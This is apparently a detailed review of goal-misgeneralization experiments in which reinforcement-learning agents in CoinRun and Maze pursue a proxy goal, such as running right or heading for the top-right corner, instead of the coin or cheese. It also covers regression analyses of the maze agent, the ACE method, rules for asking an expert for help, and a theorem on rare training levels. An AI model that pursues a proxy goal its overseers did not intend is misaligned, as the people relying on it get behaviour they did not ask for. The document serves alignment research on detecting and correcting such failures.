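| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Anywhere in a set percentage of levels, otherwise at the end | PPO, no memory, 100,000 levels | Coins anywhere | Not stated | 2% greatly reduced misses, and more helped further |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Within a top right region of size 1 to 16 in every level | PPO, no memory, 100,000 levels | Cheese anywhere | Not stated | Agents relied on location until the region was quite large |
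| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Within the rightmost 20% in every level | V-MPO, with memory, about 100 million levels | Coins anywhere | 10 seeds, 1,000 episodes each | Agents found coins anywhere |

### Why a small range was enough in CoinRun but not in Maze

The experiments in the table differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. The DeepMind agents were trained with a different method, V-MPO, had a memory, and had access to about a thousand times as many levels. Any of these might have helped. Isolating the effect of the game would require training the same kind of agent in both CoinRun and Maze with the same relative placement range, which neither team did. The explanations below are therefore conjectures that fit the results.

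The amount of variation needed may depend on how often the habit misses the reward. Placing the coin in "the rightmost 20%", which Shah and colleagues describe as mild diversity, puts it before the end in two of every three levels. If a running agent misses those coins as often as it misses random ones, the habit fails in about 27% of training levels, more than thirty times the share in the series with 2% random coins. The DeepMind agents therefore had frequent practice with coins that were not at the end, so their success does not show that CoinRun agents learn from slight variation in position.

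The maze result is better explained by a broader habit, "go to the top right region, then take the cheese", than by how often the exact-corner habit fails. With a 5-by-5 region, the exact-corner habit may fail in more than half the levels, so if frequency of failure were the explanation, the Maze agents should have started following the cheese sooner than the CoinRun agents started following the coin. The broader habit earns the full reward in every training maze. Enlarging the region leaves less of the maze where this habit would fail, but never penalizes it during training. Placing the cheese randomly in even a few mazes would penalize it, and researchers tried this in 2025 with such mazes making up less than 2% of training.

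A similar broad habit, ignoring coins for the first 80% of the level and then collecting the one that appears, would also have worked for the DeepMind agents, but they evidently did not learn it. One likely reason is that CoinRun's picture follows the character and levels vary in length, so a single picture rarely shows how much of the level the character has covered. To ignore early coins, the agent would have to track its progress, and it would gain nothing by doing so. In Maze, the picture shows the whole maze, so the top right is easy to find because it is always in the same part of the picture.

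The layout of the levels could matter too. In CoinRun, running right takes the agent past every horizontal position, and so near every coin. The agent can keep this habit and only has to add collecting a coin when one comes into view. In Maze, the paths branch, and the route to the corner may not pass near the cheese. To collect it, the mouse has to leave that route at the right junction, perhaps long before it gets close to the cheese, so seeking the cheese has to replace the habit of going to the corner.

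The tests also required different kinds of generalization. The series with 2% random coins required interpolation, because the test coins lay in the same kinds of places as some of the training coins. This series is not strictly a moved-object test, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it departs from their rule of keeping the test conditions out of training. The experiments with a placement range required extrapolation, because many of the test objects lay outside the area where the agent had learned to find them.

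Extrapolation may have been easier in CoinRun than the percentages suggest. A coin 30% of the way along the level is in a new position on the map, but on the screen it approaches the character from the right like any other coin. In Maze, cheese at the bottom left appears in a part of the picture where the network has never seen cheese. The early layers of a convolutional network can recognize it there, since they apply the same filters everywhere. The later layers of such agents usually have separate weights for each part of the picture, and training would not have taught them to connect cheese at the bottom left with any move. One could test this explanation by training the Maze agent on a picture centred on the mouse, with the cheese kept to a small region. If the agent then followed the cheese outside that region, the view would be an important part of the difference between the two environments.

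The character in CoinRun also starts at the left edge, so even a coin placed "anywhere" in the level is always ahead of it. An agent that runs right and picks up any coin that comes into view would therefore pass both teams' tests, even if it could not look for a coin in any other direction. Starting the character in the middle of the level, with the coin on its left, would show whether the agent turns round.

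## Maze agents that go to the moved cheese only sometimes, 2023

In training, an agent could have earned the full reward by going to the top right region and taking whatever cheese it found there. In 2023 a team led by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner tested whether one of Langosco's agents had learned this habit. The agent had been trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region, and the team tested it with cheese anywhere in the maze. In many mazes it left the route to the corner to fetch cheese outside the region, which the habit doesn't explain, though in others it passed the cheese by.

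The agent always starts at the bottom left of a maze between 3 and 25 squares on a side. It trained until it reached the cheese in nearly every training maze. The program draws each move at random from the network's probabilities, so two runs through the same maze can end in different places.

### What readers predicted

Before publishing its results, the team invited outsiders to predict them. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described the training and asked readers where the agent would go and which features of a maze would influence it. Team members had recorded their own predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias.

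Most readers who replied expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was close. One, who had already discussed the results with the team, guessed that the cutoff would be about five squares and that straight-line distance would matter rather than distance through the maze. Another also expected a cutoff, and thought the mouse would do worse when it had to go down or left, because it had little practice in those directions during training. A third thought the mouse would go to the cheese in very small mazes and to the top right first in very large ones.

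They were right about the mixture, but success fell gradually with distance rather than at a cutoff, and distance through the maze also mattered. One reader was 90% confident that the mouse would take the cheese more often when the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was short, and this effect was the strongest in the team's analysis. The reader was also 92% confident that the number of steps between the cheese and the corner would have the same effect, but its effect had the opposite sign when the other distances were held fixed.

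### The decision square

The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually share their first stretch, and the square where they split is called the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and the mouse's path doesn't reveal which of the two it is seeking. In a maze with a decision square, a mouse that went straight to the corner would never reach the cheese, so the chance rate is zero and the raw success rate needs no correction.

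In March 2023, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues published their first results in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reporting that the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of their test mazes. For a fuller analysis in a later paper with the same title, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the 5-by-5 training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

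This failure is milder than one might expect from Langosco's finding that agents relied on location until the region was quite large. But 71.4% is an average over all the maze sizes the generator produced, and many of those mazes are small. Another researcher tested the same agent in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, always with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and it reached the cheese in about 40% of them. A success rate for this agent therefore means little without the maze sizes and cheese positions.

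In some of the remaining 28.6% of runs, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the top right corner. Turner and colleagues admitted that they had at first dismissed such runs as exceptions, because they had expected to find one tendency to go to the cheese and another to go to the corner.

### Which distances predict the choice

From watching recordings, the team suspected that the choice depended on how far the decision square, the cheese and the corner lay from one another. They tested this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability p, here the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese:

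log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a distance and each b is a coefficient fitted to the data. A negative coefficient means that the mouse reaches the cheese less often as that distance grows, if the other distances stay the same. The team also penalized large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful variables towards zero.

In the March analysis, Turner and colleagues fitted the formula to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Using four distances, the formula correctly predicted the outcome in 83.3% of the held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". Three of the coefficients were negative, as expected: −2.786 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, −1.084 for the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and −0.623 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fourth,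 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top right region, was +1.326, which the team could not explain.

Mini and colleagues started again with eleven variables and tried each alone. Six beat the 71.4% accuracy of always guessing "cheese". The table lists their accuracy alone, their coefficients in the formula with all six, and the coefficients in the final three-variable version.

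| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient, six variables | Coefficient, three variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese to top right region, straight line | 77.5% | +0.282 | left out |
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to top right region, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 | left out |
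| Cheese to top right square, steps | 73.2% | +1.142 | left out |

(The paper prints the −0.523 with a plus sign. This is probably a slip, because the accompanying text treats the sign as stable and the team's earlier account of the same regression has a minus.)

The six variables together predicted 84.1% of held-out outcomes, and the final three predicted 82.4%, averaged over ten random splits that each held out a fifth of the mazes. Compared with always guessing "cheese", using the three distances removes more than a third of the errors. The remaining errors could come from unmeasured features or from the random draw of moves. One run per maze is not enough to distinguish these causes, but running the agent 50 times in each of a few hundred mazes would be.

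The fitted formula also shows roughly how large the effects are. Its constant b₀ is 1.355, and its coefficients make sense only if the team rescaled the distances, presumably to a standard deviation of one. If so, the mouse's predicted chance of reaching the cheese is 79% when all three distances are average, and 49% when the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner and the other two distances stay the same. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact coefficients and put more trust in their signs.

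Two of the example mazes in the March article show the effect of the corner. In one, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner. In the other, it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

A member of the team also plotted the success rate directly, in the discussion under the article by Turner and colleagues. The heat map groups 10,000 random mazes with a decision square by how far left of the corner and how far below it the cheese lies. The success rate is 100% in the 5-by-5 area where the cheese was placed in training, and it falls unevenly with distance from that area.

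The map doesn't depend on the regression formula, but it mixes the effect of distance with the effect of maze size, because cheese can lie far from the corner only in a large maze. The patch with the fewest mazes has 35, so chance alone could shift its success rate by about 17 percentage points either way.

### Correlated distances

One reader objected that the distances are correlated, which can make even the sign of a regression coefficient misleading. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line, and the correlation between these two distances is 0.886. The regression can separate their effects only through mazes where the two distances diverge, such as those where the cheese is just behind a wall.

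In reply, the team calculated how much the overlap inflates the uncertainty of each coefficient, using the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one variable's variation that the other variables predict. Mini and colleagues treat a value above 4 as a warning. With all six variables in the formula, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right had factors of about 108 each, so their separate coefficients mean very little. With the final three, the factor was 1.05 for the distance from cheese to corner and about 4.65 for the two distances from the decision square. The objection therefore hardly affects the finding about the corner, but it does apply to the claim that steps and straight-line distance have separate effects.

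Mini and colleagues also checked whether the signs were stable over 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the final three variables never changed sign. Those three also kept their signs when the team fitted the formula to 200 random selections from the six variables. In their reply to the reader, which drew on a larger set of variables, the team mentioned a few sign changes for the distance from cheese to corner.

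Random splits of one sample share most of their mazes, so a second sample is a harder test. The team ran another 10,000 mazes and got broadly similar results, except that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese no longer helped in some regressions. Even in the first sample, leaving out that distance lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about seven mazes in a held-out set of 1,048. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%.

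The team also tested the effect of the number of steps experimentally. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to set off towards the cheese. The questionnaire had raised the suspicion that a long walk lowers success only because it gives the mouse more chances to stray. That can't be the only reason, because the edits changed the mouse's first move, before it had any chance to stray. Similar edits for straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

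Mini and colleagues then fitted the three-variable formula to the 13 agents with regions from 3 to 15 squares on a side, using about 550 mazes for each. The agents with regions of 1 and 2 never went after cheese outside the top right. The coefficients for steps and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13 agents. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. So the agents follow the cheese less often when the walk is long, and much less often when the cheese is far from the corner, but the evidence for a separate effect of straight-line distance is weak.

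### Three readings of a mixed success rate

Turner's team preferred to describe the agent as having several drives that are active in different contexts. This description comes from shard theory, the hypothesis that reinforcement learning produces separate tendencies, or "shards", each triggered most strongly by situations like those in which it earned reward. In training, the cheese was always near the corner, and it was usually near the mouse by the time the mouse had to choose between the two. The tendency to go to the cheese should therefore be strongest when the cheese is close to both the corner and the mouse at that decision point, and weaken as it gets farther from either.

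The theory had also led Turner to propose, before the project began, a test of whether straight-line distance matters after accounting for the number of steps. He deserves credit for the advance prediction, but it concerns the least secure of the three effects. The theory is also flexible, because almost any feature that affects the choice could count as part of what triggers a drive.

On a second reading, the agent follows a single route-finding rule in which each destination counts for less the further away it is. Give the cheese a fixed value C and the corner a fixed value K, and let c and k be the steps to each from the decision square. The mouse goes to the cheese if

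C·γᶜ > K·γᵏ,

where γ is a discount below 1. Only the difference between c and k matters, so a longer walk to the corner should make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese. A reader of the March article made this point about the puzzling +1.326.

The +1.142 coefficient in the table also fits this rule. In a maze without loops, the route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is c + k. If c is fixed, a longer route means a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. The team treated both positive coefficients as statistical artefacts, and they may be, but this rule predicts both signs.

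The rule explains the strongest effect in the data much less well. It doesn't explain why cheese should count for less when its straight-line distance from the corner is large, or why the mouse should refuse a two-square detour but accept a four-square one. The discount used in training is also very weak, with γ at 0.999, so cheese 50 steps away keeps 95% of its value. The team sketched a richer rule in which the agent gains a little reward each turn for being near the corner, gains a fixed amount from the cheese, and ignores that cheese ends the episode. The agent would then give up little reward by going to cheese near the corner. The team doubted that this rule would fit the data in detail but did not test it.

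The third interpretation is that the agent has only partly learned to seek the cheese. One reader argued that the mixed behaviour was fragile, and that a slight change in training would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese. The reader suggested scattering 25 possible cheese squares over the whole maze instead of using the 25 in the corner region.

Turner disagreed about slight changes in general. The network was large enough for the task, since one with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Even the agent with the 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the corner. But Turner thought the scattered squares had a good chance of working.

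The agent already reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, so "unfinished" can't simply mean that it needed more practice. If the agent learned to go to the corner before it learned to find cheese, training would have stopped correcting the corner habit once that habit no longer reduced its reward. The team didn't test whether the agent learned in this order.

Evidence from inside the network is consistent with more than one of these interpretations. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The researcher who tested the bottom right corner found channels in the last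 convolutional layer that correspond to directions such as "up". When the cheese was in the training region, a strong "up" signal nearly always pointed along the route to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the signal often pointed to the corner, and the mouse usually went up anyway. Switching that channel off raised success with cheese in the bottom right corner from 40% to 52%.

### Behaviour that would separate the readings

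The regressions use only one outcome per maze, and all three readings allow a mouse to reach the cheese in 71% of mazes. Placing the mouse on every square of the same maze and noting its most probable move from each would help more. Under the simple discounting rule, a mouse that chooses the cheese at the decision square should never turn back, because each step takes it closer to the cheese and further from the corner. If straight-line nearness to the cheese triggers a separate drive, the mouse might turn back where the route first leads away from the cheese. The team drew such maps for many mazes and suspected that the agent's priorities shift with its position, but did not count how often this happens.

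Another test is to start the mouse in the top right corner, with the cheese at a distance. A mouse with a drive towards the corner should tend to stay there unless the cheese is close. The discounting rule also allows the mouse to stay, but the choice then depends on the number of steps to the cheese, not on its position in the picture. If the mouse leaves the corner and then gets lost, poor route-finding is a better explanation than a competing destination.

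Training with cheese on the scattered squares would not distinguish the first reading from the third. An agent trained that way from the start would get no special reward near the corner, so shard theory also predicts that it would follow the cheese. A more telling experiment would train the existing agent a little further with cheese in a few new places, then repeat the regression with cheese in places it still hasn't seen. If the agent is an unfinished cheese-seeker, the effect of the corner should disappear everywhere at about the same time. If it instead has separate drives tied to context, it should improve first in mazes that resemble the new training mazes, and the distance from cheese to corner should still predict its misses in the others.

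## Coins collected by accident and two attempted remedies, 2023 to 2024

In their maze analysis, Mini and colleagues could discard every maze where the route to the corner also led to the cheese. CoinRun levels are harder to sort because whether a character running right touches a coin depends on the timing of its jumps and the positions of the enemies. A coin-collection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measured rate of accidental collection for comparison.

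Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to get their baseline. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI, and four colleagues used a cruder baseline in *CoinRun*, an agent that takes no input from the picture and picks at random among moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected 55.50% of randomly placed coins. The team's ordinary agent, trained with coins in a fixed position, collected 59.13%.

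The 59.13% rate is less than four points above the 55.50% expected from random rightward movement. Without that baseline, a reader could take it to mean that the agent goes after the coin more often than not. The baseline is this high partly because a randomly placed coin is usually nearer the start than one at the end, which leaves fewer hazards to survive on the way. A different rule for placing coins, or a different mix of difficulties, would change the chance rate, so the 55.50% can't simply be applied to other experiments.

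### Where the extra 3.63 points might come from

The ordinary agent played 50,000 test levels, so luck in the draw of levels can't explain a difference of 3.63 points. Armstrong's team thought it plausible that the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. A character that survives longer passes more coins and hits some by accident.

To check this, the team studied the agent's behaviour and found that it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it. In the paper's example, the agent has reached the right wall and jumps up and down while the coin lies in view behind it.

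This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. The paper doesn't report how often the agent turned towards a coin, and a tendency that changed the outcome in one level out of 28 would be easy to overlook. Better survival alone could also explain the increase. If a runner that ignores coins hits three quarters of those it lives to reach, the baseline's 55.5% means that it gets as far as the coin in 74% of levels. An agent that gets that far in 79% of levels would then collect just over 59% of the coins without pursuing them.

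But the calculation assumes that both agents hit the same share of the coins they pass, and they may not. The baseline jumps about a third of the time for no reason, so it passes through more of the space where coins can lie. A skilled agent that jumps only when it needs to might hit fewer by accident. Its chance rate could then be below 55.50%, which would mean it collected some of its coins deliberately.

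That would fit the slight attraction to coins that Langosco and colleagues found in their own fixed-coin agent. *CoinRun* notes that its scores look quite different from theirs, and that one of the earlier authors confirmed the use of a different baseline and found the new scoring method reasonable. One team also measured how often the agent missed the coin and the other how often it collected it, and a death lowers the miss rate without raising the collection rate.

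Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no attraction when they hid the coin from their fixed-coin agent. The three teams trained their agents separately, so one agent may have been slightly attracted to coins while another was not.

### Correcting the rate for chance

The correction used earlier for the maze is (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the collection rate and b is the chance rate. For the ordinary agent, it gives 0.0363/0.4450, or about 8%. Armstrong's team also tested two versions of their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which scored 65.42% and 71.70%. The table shows every score corrected twice, once with the random baseline as the chance rate and once with the ordinary agent's 59.13%. The second correction is right if the ordinary agent collected coins only by accident and the ACE agents are as good at surviving as the ordinary agent.

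| Agent | Coins collected | Corrected, b = 55.50% | Corrected, b = 59.13% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random rightward movement | 55.50% | 0% | not applicable |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% | 8% | 0% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | 65.42% | 22% | 15% |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 36% | 31% |

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for the ordinary agent but little for the best one. The paper describes ACE as more than a four-fold improvement because it scores 16.20 points above the baseline, compared with 3.63 for the ordinary agent. If those 3.63 points come from dodging hazards, as the team suggests, that ratio compares coin-seeking with survival. ACE's gain of 12.57 points over the ordinary agent is a safer summary.

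The correction assumes that the agent collects every coin the baseline would have hit, that any further coins come from pursuit, and that a perfect coin-seeker would score 100%. Deaths break all three assumptions. If the baseline often dies early, b is too low, and the formula counts ordinary skill as pursuit. If the agent itself often dies, the formula understates its pursuit. An agent that always heads for the coin but dies on the way in 10% of levels would score 90%, which the formula would convert to 78%. Deaths can also depend on the coin, since an agent that leaves a safe route for a coin over lava takes a risk that the baseline never took on purpose.

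Running the same agent twice on each test level, once with the coin visible and once with it hidden, would avoid most of these problems. The number of coins it collects only when they are visible, minus the number it collects only when they are hidden, measures how much seeing the coin affects that agent, given its skill and way of jumping.

### Two candidate goals from unlabelled levels

ACE starts from the fact that images of levels with moved coins can show that "get the coin" and "get to the right" are different goals, even if nobody tells the agent which one is rewarded. Its method in *CoinRun* has five steps.

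1. The agent trains in ordinary levels and keeps examples of situations that brought a reward and situations that did not. Each example consists of the last two pictures, so that it shows movement, with a bar across the top whose shade of grey encodes the action.
2. The agent explores 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 time steps. It gets no reward there, and the pictures carry no labels.
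3. ACE compares the new pictures with the old examples and produces two reward functions that both fit the old examples. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end, the other to getting the coin.
4. The agent either pursues both goals, by maximizing the average of the two functions, or shows a person two pictures, one that scores highly under each function, and asks which is correct.
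5. After the person has chosen the coin, the agent trains for another 100,000 time steps in levels with moved coins. It uses the chosen function as its reward and never receives the game's own.

The version that pursued both goals, listed in the table as the "prudent" agent, scored 65.42%. The version that asked scored 71.70% in 50,000 further levels.

ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't give the formulas for the third step. It does place the method among diversification approaches, which train several models to fit the same labelled data by different features. One published example that it describes is DivDis, by Lee, Yao and Finn. DivDis gives a single network several outputs, requires all of them to be right on the labelled data, and penalizes the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data:

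I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b)/(p(a)·p(b))]

Here a and b are the predictions of two outputs, "reward" or "no reward", and the sum runs over the four combinations. Suppose each output predicts a reward in 10% of the unlabelled pictures. If both respond to the end wall, they predict rewards in the same pictures, and I is 0.47 bits. If one responds to the wall and the other to the coin, and the wall and coin appear independently, both appear in 1% of pictures and I is zero. The penalty therefore encourages the outputs to respond to different features when the new pictures show those features separately. If every coin in the new pictures were also beside the wall, the pictures could not distinguish the two goals.

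The human answer settles what the training reward left open. The prudent agent works without that answer, which puts it at a disadvantage that the rules of the game may partly explain. Collecting the coin ends the episode, so an agent that takes a coin halfway along gives up the half of its reward that comes from reaching the end. To earn both halves, it would have to run to the end first and then come back for the coin.

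The ACE agents practised in levels with moved coins, so theirs is not a strict moved-object test. The ordinary agent had no such practice, and a fair control would give it the same 100,000 steps with "get to the right" as the reward. However, those steps are only 0.05% of the 200 million in the original training, so extra practice with obstacles is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 12 points.

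In one example level, the ordinary agent stayed at the right wall, jumping, while the ACE agent turned back and fetched the coin. This is the best evidence that the ACE agent pursued the coin, because a habit of moving right would not make it turn back. In another level, the coin lay next to monsters. The ordinary agent stayed on the left and got stuck, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. Collecting it ends the level before the monsters matter. Both levels are chosen examples, and the paper does not report how often the agent turned back.

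Armstrong's team was testing its own company's method, which outsiders could not inspect. Kahn (2023) reported the result in *Fortune* as the start-up's claim, with the condition that it hold up in real-world testing. The paper also lacks an upper benchmark, such as the score of an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, so it is hard to tell whether a better agent could have collected the 28% of coins that the best version missed.

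### An agent that can ask an expert

ACE changes what the agent pursues, whereas Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, left the agent as it was and let it ask for help when something seemed unfamiliar. They used PPO to train a "weak" agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an "expert" on levels with moved coins. The weak agent then played levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that time step. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

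Five of the rules for asking used the weak agent's probabilities for its next action, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation will be unsure what to do. For example, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action was too low, or when the entropy −Σ p log p was too high. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The other three rules used the probability of the action the agent actually drew, or the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities.

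The team set the thresholds using the agent's confidence on ordinary levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent would have asked in the 20% of time steps on those levels where it was least confident. This let the team compare rules that asked equally often.

The weak agent did better with each of the five rules than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and the rules worked about equally well. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues show the size of the gains only in graphs.

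Expert help at the wall comes late, and a single step of it achieves little. The expert may move the character one step left, but if the weak agent is confident again there, it will go back to the wall.

Two further rules used Deep SVDD to detect unusual pictures. This method trains a network f to map pictures from ordinary levels close to a centre c, then measures how unusual a new picture x is by the distance ‖f(x) − c‖. One rule applied it to the game picture itself and barely beat the first five rules, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. The other applied it to the activations of the weak agent's second-to-last layer and did clearly better.

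The team then tried an agent that asked for help with the same probability at every step. It did significantly better than the five rules based on action probabilities and about as well as the rules based on unusual pictures. Random asking is the baseline here, as the chance rate is for coins. Replacing some of a coin-ignoring agent's moves with a coin-seeker's should raise the score whenever it happens, so beating the agent without help doesn't show that a rule picks good moments. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because it spreads the help over the whole level, including the part before the agent passes the coin. The rule based on the second-to-last layer also asked throughout the level, and they found no link between its requests and the appearance of a coin.

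A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods across 19 tasks and subtracted a penalty for the expert's help from the score. Asking for help at random, with a suitable probability, again beat more elaborate methods in several tasks, and no method came first in more than three. In 10 of the 19 tasks, rules based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD, reversing the earlier ranking. The study's CoinRun task changed the difficulty of the levels but not the coin's position, so it doesn't test whether asking for help works when the coin has moved.

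### Whether the network registers the coin

A coin in the middle of a level did not prompt the weak agent to ask the expert for help. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers that chose at every step between the weak agent's action and the expert's. The controllers learned in levels with moved coins, which a usable rule could not do, so they only show how much room there was for improvement. Both did far better than all the rules for asking, and better than the expert playing alone, presumably because each agent could make up for some of the other's mistakes.

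One controller received the game picture and called on the expert in 11.4% of time steps with the coin present and never with it absent. The other received only the activity of the weak agent's second-to-last layer and called on the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second controller tended to call on the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

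The thresholds also suggest that moving the coins did not generally make the agent less sure of its actions. A threshold that would have made the agent ask in a given percentage of steps in ordinary levels made it ask in very nearly the same percentage with moved coins. If the agent had been less sure, that percentage should have risen.

The inference still goes further than the evidence. The second controller did very well without using the coin, so it had little need to extract faint information about it. The team explains the controller's strategy by noting that many coins lay on ledges, but that alone should have led to more requests with the coin present, and there were fewer. The second-to-last layer also comes late in the network, so earlier layers may detect the coin and later ones may drop the information because the choice of action doesn't need it. In the follow-up study, giving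 a controller the raw picture worked better than giving it only the agent's internal features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19 tasks. The weakness may have little to do with coins, since Danesh and colleagues conclude that agents trained only to act alone do not acquire helpful, easily extracted information about their own uncertainty.

Earlier work had found a coin detector in an agent of this kind. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, examined a CoinRun agent whose network had no memory. It had trained with PPO for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as long as the agents of Langosco and colleagues, and the coin was always at the end of the level. The team grouped the activity of a middle layer into recurring patterns and found one that responded to coins and others that responded to buzzsaws, walls and platforms. In one recording, the agent's estimate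 of its chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

That shape happened to be next to a wall, where coins had always been. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, applied the same tools to levels with moved coins. In ordinary levels the coin had seemed to raise the value estimate, but after the move it generally didn't. Several patterns that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground also replaced the single coin pattern. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed sensitive to the coin in a way that depended on the coin's surroundings.

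Hilton replied that their test had changed more than the coin's position. The agent had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. He also distinguished two possible causes. The coin detector might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or it might respond as before but contribute less to the value estimate. He expected a mixture of both. He fully agreed that the agent's behaviour was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

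To test what a detector contributes, Hilton's team edited the network to suppress its buzzsaw pattern, and the share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network was still detecting many of them by other means. They used this test on hazards but not on the coin. Suppressing the coin pattern in levels with moved coins would show whether the agent collects any of those coins because it detects them.

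### A different goal or a missing perception

A test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) depends only on whether an agent's behaviour changes with the coin. If the agent still travels to the end of the level when the coin is guaranteed, it did not intend to get the coin. If it gives up the journey when someone puts the coin directly in front of it, getting the coin was intended. An agent whose network doesn't register a moved coin might still have the right goal, but the test cannot distinguish it from an agent that detects the coin and runs on, because both would fail.

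The eyesight explanation, that the ordinary CoinRun agent wants coins but cannot see them, assumes a goal for which there is no independent evidence. An agent that wanted coins and expected them by the end wall should look elsewhere when it finds none, but the ordinary agent kept jumping at the wall. Defenders of the explanation can reply that a network that doesn't detect coins can't detect that one is missing either. But then none of the agent's behaviour depends on coins, and the simpler explanation that it goes right predicts the same behaviour.

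The requests for help at the wall look like an exception, but the agent's unfamiliarity with that position could explain them. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had little or no experience of standing at the wall, and its action probabilities there would be uncertain whether or not it could recognize a coin. This explanation is simpler than Trinh and colleagues' suggestion that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin to find, and it fits better with their later conclusion that the agent doesn't represent the coin.

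Perception and goal are also hard to separate in a network that learned both from the same reward. Once the agent collected nearly all the coins by running right, training did not reinforce detecting a coin away from the wall or acting on it. Even detecting an object does not guarantee pursuit, since some later robot policies attend to an object without reaching it.

It matters for the remedy whether the network already detects the coin but doesn't use it, or hasn't learned to detect it. To test this, one could freeze the layers that process the picture and retrain only the last layers, with rewards for moved coins. If the agent soon learned to follow the coin, the information was already there. If it learned only after the earlier layers were free to change, the network first had to learn to detect the coin. Misses fell sharply when coins were placed randomly in 2% of training levels, but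 this doesn't settle which is true, because those agents trained every layer from the start. ACE can work either way, since it looks for the coin in saved pictures and then retrains the agent. A rule that uses the agent's internal state to decide when to ask works only if the coin affects that state before the agent passes it.

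## How rare moved-cheese levels can be in training, 2025

If an agent's ordinary training contained enough levels that penalize the habit, it would need neither a second candidate goal nor an expert's help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many are enough by varying α, the fraction of distinguishing levels in training, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also proved two theorems, one explaining why a small fraction can leave the habit in place and the other why a different training objective would rule it out.

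### What a small training share permits

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the first theorem assumes only that training stops within a margin ε of the highest possible average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proof constructs a policy that always takes the best action for reaching the corner and ignores the cheese.

1. In the fraction 1 − α of training levels that are non-distinguishing, this policy earns the highest possible return, because that is how the definition picks those levels out.
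2. In the remaining fraction α it loses at most 1 per level, because no return is above 1 or below 0.
3. Its average loss over all training levels is therefore at most α.
4. If α ≤ ε, the policy is within the margin, and training may stop there.

Suppose α is 0.01, so 10 of 1,000 training levels have moved cheese, and each piece is worth a return of about 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner and never touches moved cheese collects 990 pieces, averaging about 0.99 out of a possible 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may produce this mouse, but training that gets within 0.005 can't. A mouse that fetches the moved cheese half the time loses only 0.005, which is still within that limit, so training closer to the optimum need not remove the habit all at once.

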